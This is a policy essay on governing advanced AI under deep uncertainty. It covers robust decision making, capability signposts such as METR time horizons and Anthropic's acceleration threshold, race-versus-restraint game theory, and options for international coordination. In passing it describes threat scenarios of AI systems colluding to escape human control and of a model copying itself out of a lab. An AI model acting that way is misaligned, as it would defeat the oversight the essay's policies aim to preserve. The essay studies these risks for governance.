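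The choice of scenarios matters just as much. A has the smallest maximum regret without the take-off column, and B has the smallest without the slow column. Britain's health department in effect removed the slow column when it kept only the AI scenarios with highly capable systems. It had reasons for this, but a department that did the same with this table would recommend strict licensing, and might not notice that its choice of scenarios had determined the recommendation.

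C's score of 5 in a take-off also assumes that the triggers work. If the government reacts too late, C may do no better than A. In that case, C's score falls to 0, its largest regret rises to 7, and licensing becomes the better choice. C stays ahead only if it scores more than 1 in a take-off. Finding such thresholds is more useful than debating whether the right score is 5 or 6.

### Robust decision making

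These sums are easy to do by hand for three policies and three futures. Robust decision making extends the idea to thousands of futures. Lempert and Popper trace it to RAND in the early 1990s, when one of them was working on climate change and the other on eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how an imperfect computer model could still help people make decisions.

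*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out four principles: consider hundreds to millions of scenarios, look for robust strategies instead of optimal ones, let strategies adapt as information arrives, and have people and computers explore the results together. Its definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about values. A trade minister and a security chief might agree on all the effects of licensing and still rate it differently. A robust strategy should do reasonably well by both their standards.

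The work goes round in a cycle, which Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of assumptions under which the plan fails.
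4. They revise the plan, compare the costs of the alternatives and, if necessary, start again.

Lempert and colleagues start with a policy and search for conditions that would make it fail. Those conditions become the scenarios worth discussing, whereas the British team wrote its AI scenarios first and left departments to test policies against them. Starting from the policy makes it harder to overlook a future just because nobody found it interesting.

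The best-documented result comes from the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water agency that adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 without accounting for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, counting a case as a failure if costs were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120. Three of the six uncertain factors caused the failures, and only in combination: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger climate effect than expected on imported water.

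RAND then kept the plan's first steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between supply and demand had passed a set threshold, the agency would take corrective action. That alone cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water cut them to 25, and the agency adopted this combined plan.

The monitoring and the threshold achieved most of the improvement, which is encouraging for policy C. But counting failures gives all 200 cases equal weight, which implicitly treats them as equally likely. Water shortages also develop slowly enough for a check every five years, and the agency could carry out the response itself.

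RAND's second example is from 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers that cover terrorism. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress paid almost any share of those owners' losses. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly, but Congress had other reasons to renew it, and RAND is judging its own influence. The water agency is stronger evidence that the method affects decisions, because its managers used the comparison to choose a plan.

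Applying the full method to AI is difficult because nobody has a tested model of how a licensing rule changes the chance of losing control of an AI system. Running an untested model a thousand times would mostly produce more guesses. But officials can still start with a policy and look for its breaking point without a computer. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a way to do this with written rules. The analyst keeps the setting fixed and gives an AI system more independence in three steps. At first it assists a person who stays in control, then it completes a limited task that a person reviews, and finally it acts across many settings with little review. The breakpoint is the first step at which the rules no longer connect what the system does to an institution that must answer for it.

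This would make a useful supplement to the British scenarios, particularly Take-Off, where several conditions change at once.

### What Britain tells its departments

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises, including a stress test in which officials ask who would gain or lose from a policy in each scenario and what they would have to start, stop or change now. Actions that help in several scenarios deserve priority.

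In another exercise, officials test plans against shocks by considering what would happen if a policy they rely on failed, a trend stopped unexpectedly, or something they had ruled out occurred. For example, a government might require AI systems to pass safety checks and then discover that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses.

The remaining exercise is backcasting, or working backwards from a future to the present. RAND's players started from a disaster, but British departments start from a future they want. Suppose ministers want something like Augmented Growth, where allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone complies. To have inspections working by 2030, they might need trained inspectors with legal access to AI companies by 2029, a law by 2028 and a draft agreement with allies in 2027. These dates are only an illustration, but they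 show how backcasting turns a goal for 2030 into a task for next year. The office also tells departments to separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence, which is wise, since the draft agreement depends on other governments.

Policies that changed as a result are much harder to find. The office reports wide use of its scenarios. Its health department case study describes how staff coded interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists by theme and used them to sharpen the scenarios, but it names no policy that the department changed. Departments may have changed policies without announcing it, but the public evidence that this kind of analysis alters decisions comes from fields such as water supply. The office could improve the evidence by asking each department to record what it plans to do before the exercise and what it decides afterwards.

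### Signposts for AI

An adaptive policy needs signposts, which are observable events agreed in advance as signs that the world is moving towards a given scenario. A signpost becomes a trigger when someone attaches an action to it. Under the British guidance, departments should consider how they would know which future was approaching and what they would have to measure. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has published its own AI scenarios, wants governments to pair scenarios with specific, quantified projections.

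METR's measure of task length is an obvious candidate because it is numerical, shows a clear trend and is maintained outside the AI companies. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. No model met the standard on work that requires judgement, so the measure is of little use for predicting how soon AI could run a ministry.

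METR's time-horizon measure is also imprecise. In March, Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate of 12 hours for one model had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a government had set a trigger at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had passed it. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of the November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

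ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, while the hours themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, AI covers a factor of 2.3 in just over four months, so an error of that size would mean acting on a trigger stated in hours about four months early or late. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples are not always equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since the irregularity lies mostly below half an hour, it matters less for triggers set at days or weeks.

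A government's response time is a bigger problem than this imprecision. Suppose a government wants stricter rules in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If parliament has already passed the rules and officials need nine months to put them into effect, the length of tasks AI can complete will double two and a half times in the meantime. The trigger for acting therefore has to be set at about 28 hours, which AI has already passed. If the government must write the law first and takes three years, roughly what the European Union needed for its AI Act, task length will double ten times, and the trigger would have to be set at about nine minutes.

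A government can do little about the doubling time, but it can respond faster by passing the strict rules in advance and keeping them inactive until they are needed.

### Who watches, and who decides

METR has limited capacity. It says that a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, that it skips some models and that its published results are not a complete record. Those results also cover only public models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could fill some of these gaps if companies had to show them the models those results leave out.

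The companies have also proposed signposts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems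 and write code. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss large gains in capability.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it is to establish that a company has passed a trigger. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

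At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its investigation, argued the next day that Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

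*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what followed. On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction. But a government that had tied emergency rules to this threshold could have spent the week arguing about whether the rules applied.

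Outsiders could not settle the matter either. METR had unusually deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors, which is a legitimate concern that a government inspector with a duty of secrecy could address. Anthropic also controls the wording of its triggers, and it brought three new versions of the policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but a public trigger should not depend on a text that the company it binds can rewrite.

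### Are robust policies just bland compromises?

A critic of policy C could say that governments choose monitoring when they can't agree on anything else. It offends nobody, and in both the slow future and the take-off some bolder policy does better. This criticism has some merit, since the no-regret options from RAND's games, such as stronger cyberdefences, are sensible but would not stop a race to superintelligence.

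However, a policy that starts mild can later become strict enough to suspend the training of larger models or close a data centre, provided that the government has settled the trigger, the action and the legal authority beforehand. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) discusses a "safety valve" that loosens a policy to keep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from becoming too expensive. An AI policy could do both, tightening after a warning and relaxing if the danger does not appear. Making strict measures conditional may also make them easier to pass, because people who think a take-off is unlikely can accept a rule that they expect never to apply.

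The strict stage may not happen, given how work on Britain's influenza plans stalled. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why triggers tend to weaken. False alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to relax them. Without steady funding, indicators decay into occasional check-ins. Companies also dislike fixed triggers because vague ones give them room to bargain.

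Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would name a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. One scenario might be a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but can't improve itself, which the companies' current policies don't clearly cover. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The bond is the most valuable part of the proposal because it gives companies a financial reason to act when they are most tempted not to. The bond would work only if someone other than the company decided whether the trigger had been met.

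Staged policies fail when the harm is irreversible. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a warning is too late if an AI system has already escaped human control. In such cases the government has to impose the strict rule beforehand, as policy B does, and accept that it may regret the rule if progress slows. A sensible version of policy C would therefore require licenses from the start, but only for actions that nobody can undo.

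## Whether states should coordinate on AI risk

A government can pass a licensing law and attach triggers to it, but the law has no force over a company abroad. Many foresight reports on AI therefore recommend international cooperation. Spelled out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Some plausible futures contain harms from AI that cross borders.
2. No state can prevent those harms alone.
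3. Competition punishes a state that holds back alone.
4. A workable agreement would leave the parties better off than no agreement.
5. States must prepare the agreement before a crisis.

A reader can accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth, for example because they expect rivals to cheat. Coordination can mean anything from exchanging incident reports to enforcing a joint ban on AGI. A modest version of the argument is enough to justify exchanging reports, but justifying a ban requires all five premises in a strong form.

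### Harms that one state cannot stop

The first premise is easy to defend because it requires only that a harmful future be plausible. Even in the Ottawa scenario AI Stall, where AI hardly improves, attackers use it for biological terrorism, and an epidemic would not stay in one country. A sceptic can reply that much cross-border harm requires little diplomacy. Countries deal with most email fraud at home, for example. The harm must also be very large, so the case for coordination depends more on engineered pathogens, war between AI powers and loss of control than on fraud or lost jobs.

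Cass-Beggs and da Mota add a slower danger, gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments automate one decision after another to keep up with competitors, until people no longer matter much as workers or voters. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. The danger is more speculative, since voters could object long before they lost their influence, and it becomes an international problem only if foreign competition prevents a country from stopping the process.

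The second premise is about prevention, but a state that can't prevent a disaster may still survive one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make itself resilient whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Much of the Ottawa advice is similar, including stronger cyberdefences, isolated networks for critical systems and archives that don't depend on computers. Such measures are useful for more than AI risk, and one workshop participant compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. A foreign government also can't undo them by cheating on an agreement. But resilience mainly limits damage. Good backups would help a country recover faster from a cyberattack, though a hostile superintelligence could presumably attack them too.

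The United States would also need to coordinate with other states, even though most of the leading AI companies are American and Washington could order them to stop. Such an order would not stop China, whose top models were only months behind in 2025, according to RAND's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The United States could also try to deny China the necessary chips, but it doesn't control the supply chain by itself. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) points out that it depends on allies to make export controls work. Even a strategy of outcompeting China therefore involves coordination with allies, if not with rivals.

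### The cost of holding back alone

In the Ottawa scenario Precarious Precipice, a country can suffer by adopting too little AI or too much, so the best level is somewhere in between. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that perhaps no country can stay at that level unless all the others accept similar limits, because its competitors will feel the same pressure to go further.

How much states need to coordinate depends on who is harmed by excessive AI adoption. If a country lets an unreliable AI system run its power grid, its own citizens suffer the blackouts. In the same scenario, hasty adoption causes local disasters, and some companies collapse after investing heavily in systems that newer, cheaper ones soon surpass. Governments and firms therefore have selfish reasons to avoid such mistakes, and a cautious country might even gain an advantage.

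The claim is much stronger when success depends on being faster than someone else. An army that requires a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Similarly, an AI company that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose its customers and investors. Joint limits make sense in these cases. The Ottawa report also suggests possible limits on the overall level of automation in society, but this seems a poor subject for an agreement, because there is no accepted way to measure it and many of the costs of automating too much fall on the country that does it.

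### A choice between racing and restraint

A hypothetical example shows when competition makes states less cautious. Two states each choose whether to race towards more capable AI or show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

Racing also risks a disaster in which each state would lose L points, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do, which is roughly the combined chance from two separate 10 per cent risks. Each state's average loss is L × 10% if one races and L × 20% if both do. The table shows the basic scores minus this loss.

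| Shared loss L | Both restrain | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Each state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 15 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Restrain only if the other does |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

When L is 5, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. A promise of restraint means little here unless a state would lose by breaking it.

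When L is 15, the two states face what game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can catch a hare alone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists it among the classic social dilemmas. Neither state now wants to race if the other restrains itself, but each will race if it expects the other to, so their main problem is trust. At this value of L, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of the other restraining itself is more than 50 per cent. That threshold rises to 80 per cent if L is 12 and falls to 20 per cent if L is 18.

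When L is 30, no agreement is necessary, because a second racer would add more danger than it could gain by keeping up. The three situations are separated at L = 10 and L = 20.

Nobody knows the real value of L, so states act on their estimates of it. Suppose Beijing's estimate is 15 and Washington's is 5. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing realises this, it will race too, even though it would have kept an agreement. If Beijing's estimate is right, both end up with −1. A shared and accurate view of the danger may therefore matter more than a well-drafted agreement, and each government also has to know that the other holds that view.

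### What RAND's models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) developed a more general version at RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between normal development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to safety. One or the other is certain to build AGI. The winner receives A and the other country receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below 50 per cent, of building AGI first.

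Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20 per cent. A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Winning is worth 8 points more than losing, so the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable once the countries reach them.

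The model has no case like the one in which L is 30. Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared harm is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that expects its rival to race always races too. They acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger, which would change the game. A second racer probably would increase the danger of loss of control, since either hurried project could make a fatal mistake.

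In another version, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. They can cooperate even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. An example can use the figures above, with a shared cost of 1. Until AGI arrives, each country earns 1 point a year if both are careful and 0.8 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.2. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Mutual caution then holds if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year but breaks down if the chance is 50 per cent, because countries have less future cooperation to lose when AGI seems closer.

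Repeated play doesn't always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. The prospects for cooperation improve only when the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND studies differ on the effect of repetition, but in both, a large enough shared danger can change what rivals want.

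### How much the first to build AGI would gain

Opponents of coordination can accept the arithmetic but dispute the payoffs. If the first state to build AGI would dominate the other permanently, racing alone is worth far more than 4 points and being left behind is far worse than 0. If those payoffs are changed to 10 and −6, the states remain in a prisoner's dilemma until L reaches 70, instead of 10. The prospect of permanent dominance is the best argument against relying on goodwill, and players in the Two Moonshots game that Predd, Chessen and Smith reported wanted more aggressive measures when they believed in such an advantage.

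IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead might grow. Once a group automates AI research, its systems build better systems, which do still better research. The group could then use its lead to interfere with rivals' AI projects and build economic and military power. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress makes the first step more credible than it was a year ago.

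However, a faster pace doesn't by itself create a permanent lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its research doubles in speed. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The gap in capability has doubled, but the follower is still six months behind. For the lead to last, the leader must keep finding further accelerations that the follower can't match, or use the larger gap to hold the follower back. RAND researchers have modelled competition between blocs that differ in technology, deployment and accumulated capital. In some simulations the blocs converge, while in others the gap becomes irreversible. The simulations show that both outcomes are possible, but governments can't use them to predict which will occur.

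In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state would also have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. Stokes identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Loss of control could ruin the country that wins the race to AGI, and political upheaval could weaken it. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers.

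Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that a follower may also do well by copying the leader. It would avoid the leader's mistakes and some of its costs. Abraham and colleagues note that the incentives in their model would change if coming second were more beneficial than coming first.

None of this rules out a decisive advantage, but governments have often treated it as more certain than it is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration came to accept that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give the winner lasting dominance. According to CNAS, China's AI community does not treat AGI as its main goal in the way Silicon Valley does, although AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. If American officials overestimate how hard China is racing, they may start the race they fear. Better information about Chinese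 projects could help them avoid this serious mistake.

### Eight futures and one treaty

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios that give a sense of how American analysts imagine the results of AGI development. The scenarios vary in who benefits from AGI and whether one actor or several lead its development.

| Future | What happens | Cooperation between states |
|---|---|---|
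| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI, and the United States and its allies adopt it fastest | Allies work together and restrict rivals' access |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China build roughly equal systems | Very little between the rivals |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap, and many states, companies and other groups have it | Controls fail |
| The Corked Bottle | A serious AI accident leads to a treaty limiting AGI | Both powers sign, and both cheat |
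| The New '90s | The US government takes control of AI development and the country pulls far ahead | Washington decides who gets access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China's influence grows | China gains partners while US alliances weaken |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems work together to escape human control | None that prevents it |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and considers military action | None that prevents the crisis |

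None of the eight final scenarios includes an agreement that both the United States and China keep. The earlier scenarios that Pavel and colleagues showed interviewees included a "New Renaissance", in which AGI developed under strict controls and science flourished. The final set includes a happy future in which democracies work together, but none in which rivals do. This reflects what the team considered important more than what is possible. Still, a government that used only these scenarios could not test how well a successful agreement with China would serve it.

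### Cheating and how much checking is enough

In The Corked Bottle, Washington and Beijing both fear another accident, but each continues to fund secret work because inspections are patchy and the possible reward is large. Participants in Ottawa had a similar worry, that a country might pretend to destroy its superintelligence but continue to use it in secret.

Imperfect inspections can still be useful. In the invented example with L at 5, a state that cheats on an agreement gets 3.5 points instead of the 3 it would get by complying. If inspectors catch it early enough for the other state to catch up, both race and the cheating state gets only 1. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. But if racing alone is worth 10 points before the expected losses, undetected cheating yields 9.5, and the chance of detection has to be above about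 76 per cent.

People who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage therefore have good reason to demand strict verification, but not to reject every agreement, since 76 per cent is still well short of certainty. Discovering a secret project early enough is the harder condition to meet. If AI progress is very fast, a project that inspectors find three months late may already have succeeded.

When L is 15, neither state would gain by racing while the other kept its word, so inspections serve mainly to reassure each state that the other is complying. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will, whatever the balance of risk and reward, so credible evidence of restraint is valuable.

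### Who would lose from an agreement

An agreement can benefit the United States and China and still be unfair to everyone else. If the leading powers capped AI at its present level, companies that had already reached the cap would keep their customers and experience, while latecomers would face inspections. Pavel and colleagues compare the treaty in The Corked Bottle to the rules on nuclear weapons, under which states that have the weapons try to keep others from getting them without giving up their own. China might also call a cap unfair if it applied immediately, because that would preserve the American lead, but few American politicians would support one that let China catch up first.

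Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that if there were a single superintelligence, even citizens of established democracies might be safer with an international body controlling it, because a faction that held both the army and the strongest AI could overcome any domestic court. Rival military powers inside the body could threaten to retaliate against any member that tried to seize the superintelligence. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because those powers could also combine against countries outside the body. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence, whereas The Wild Frontier is dangerous because too many actors have AGI. An agreement that reduces one of these dangers may increase the other.

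Delay also harms people. If advanced AI would produce a cure in 2030, a five-year pause would mean the deaths of people who needed it before 2035. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared a future in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents work autonomously. It estimated that forgoing autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if doing so brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP.

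That is a great deal of money, but if an AI catastrophe cost the equivalent of 50 years' GDP, a delay that cut its probability by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points would pay for itself. The 50-year figure is hypothetical, and a government that thinks the catastrophe very unlikely would reject the delay. Most proposed agreements would also cost less, because they would not stop all autonomous AI for two decades. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a world that deliberately stopped short of AGI could be highly prosperous.

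Some experts think that slowing down could itself be dangerous. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable, while Brundage warns that racing invites disaster. A long period in which neither side knew how close the other was to AGI could be tense. But the gains from speed also depend on peace. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that AI's benefits can be realised only if competing powers keep relations stable enough for people to adapt.

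### Threatening sabotage instead

States might restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, so states that expect sabotage have little reason to try. The sabotage might escalate from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre.

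Threatening sabotage has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't rely on a rival's good faith. In the invented example, the threat works like an inspection. If sabotage would leave a lone racer with 1 point, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough to deter the racer when the prize is small, but a large prize raises that to about 76 per cent.

A nuclear state can be almost certain that an attack on its rival would bring nuclear retaliation, but a state planning a secret AI project can hope that nobody will notice, that a cyberattack on the project will fail or that its rival will back down. The LessWrong essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that this uncertainty encourages gambling. The rival would also have to attack a nuclear power over an AI system that might not work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts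 that threats to attack AI projects are credible and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and argues that the advantage of being first destroys deterrence altogether. In its account, rival governments both know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more, so both hurry. Frightened leaders might plausibly behave this way, but this is a poor argument for hurrying, because a state gains nothing by being first to build a system that then destroys it.

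Deterrence also requires some of the coordination it is supposed to replace. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, recommends communicating clearly about how a confrontation would escalate, being transparent about data centres, and building them far from cities. Governments that never spoke could easily mistake an ordinary cyberattack for the start of a war. One participant in Ottawa said that mutual assured destruction without discussion "is just mutual destruction". The threat of sabotage might be a good way to discourage cheating on an agreement, but it would be very dangerous as the only safeguard.

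### Whether states should prepare before a crisis

The crisis games give the fifth premise some support. Officials in the European exercises found that negotiating during an emergency took too long, and teams in Intelligence Rising that began talks late usually failed to agree. The repeated version of RAND's model also gives it some support, because cooperation in the model is easier to sustain while AGI is still unlikely to arrive in any particular year.

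One objection is that early negotiations may be a waste of effort if it takes a crisis to make states agree. Governments did little about pandemics until a real one frightened them, and the treaty in The Corked Bottle also comes after an accident. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves note that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and the invasion of Ukraine suddenly made possible policies that had once been unacceptable.

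This objection applies to signing an agreement early but not to drafting one. A crisis may create the will to act for only a few weeks, which is too short to invent an inspection system but may be long enough to adopt one that experts have already designed and tested. Preparation also costs much less than restraint. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to implement both "no regrets" measures and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario, as soon as possible, and they call the costs relatively modest. That is true of an emergency plan or a monitoring system, but a binding limit on AI adoption could cost a great deal if the danger never came.

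It is also hard for states to know how much time remains to coordinate. CNAS describes four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The first phase is probably the easiest time to agree, since neither side yet has a lead to protect or a reason to panic. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. States that wait for a clear sign that the second phase has begun may never get one.

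### Is the argument circular?

A critic could argue that the Ottawa workshop found a need for cooperation because its organisers had built that need into the scenarios. They favoured extreme scenarios, and three of the five involve superintelligence, which would make whoever controls it effectively all-powerful over anyone who doesn't. National measures can hardly be enough under those assumptions. CIGI also created the initiative behind the workshop "to advance the international governance that will be needed", so it had already assumed that such governance was necessary.

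This criticism is fair if anyone uses the workshop as evidence that the world needs an AI treaty. The workshop supports only the claim that states will probably need to cooperate to survive superintelligence if it arrives soon. Judging whether it will arrive soon requires separate evidence about AI progress, which a report doesn't provide by including more alarming scenarios.

Mitre and Predd explain in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that RAND accepts AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities as a credible possibility, because governments that dismissed it would have no ideas ready if it arrived. This is a reasonable defence of the organisers' choice to study extreme futures, though it doesn't show that those futures are likely.

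People also draw different conclusions from extreme scenarios. Pavel and colleagues chose high-impact futures over probable ones too, yet they emphasise American leadership and alliances as much as agreements with China. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and recommends talks with Beijing alongside several hostile measures. It says the United States should keep its technology from helping China, rehearse how it might stop a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 whose outcomes depend on whether the United States defends its lead in computing power. In the favourable one, the United States has tightened export controls, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

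Selecting extreme futures therefore can't be the whole explanation. Reports that assume a controllable AGI and a lasting first-mover advantage tend to recommend winning, while those that assume an uncontrollable AI or a catastrophic war tend to recommend restraint. A government reading any of them should look for these two assumptions first. It could then reverse each one and check whether the recommendation still holds.

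### What remains in the milder scenarios

A simple way to test the argument for circularity is to remove superintelligence and see how much is left. In the AI Stall scenario, most of the work is national. Governments can promote AI adoption, retrain workers and strengthen their cyberdefences without permission from China or the United States. Some international tasks remain, such as rules on autonomous weapons and warnings about new biological threats. The case for a global ban on AGI largely disappears, because nobody in this scenario expects to be able to build AGI before 2050.

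Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues that even widespread adoption of existing AI would be disruptive, so there is no business-as-usual scenario. But disruption that a country can handle through its own taxes, schools and labour laws is a weak reason for a treaty.

More of the argument for coordination holds in the Precarious Precipice scenario. AI has not reached AGI, but states compete to use it in their armed forces and may be one discovery away from something much more powerful. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want common standards for AI in critical systems, joint monitoring of research, and the ability to slow development if necessary. The standards and monitoring are easier to justify than the slowdown, because states would benefit from them even if the discovery never came.

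States can gain from cooperating even when the shared danger is small. In the invented example, with L at zero, each state still gets 3 points if both show restraint and 2 if both race, because an arms race wastes money. But each is tempted to cheat, so an agreement has to be narrow enough to check. States would give up little that they want by agreeing, for instance, that people must authorise the launch of nuclear weapons, though inspectors might not be able to verify every detail. They would give up much more by promising to keep AI research at a moderate pace, and that promise would be far harder to monitor.

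## How states could coordinate

Without a treaty, states can agree on the facts, warn one another about accidents, or adopt the same safety tests. Only the more demanding forms of coordination need inspectors and penalties. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but had no agreement limiting what either could build.

### Agreeing on the facts

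In the hypothetical race between two states, trouble began when one government thought the shared danger was much smaller than the other did. The easiest remedy is a joint scientific assessment, in which governments appoint scientists from many countries to review the evidence and publish the findings they agree on.

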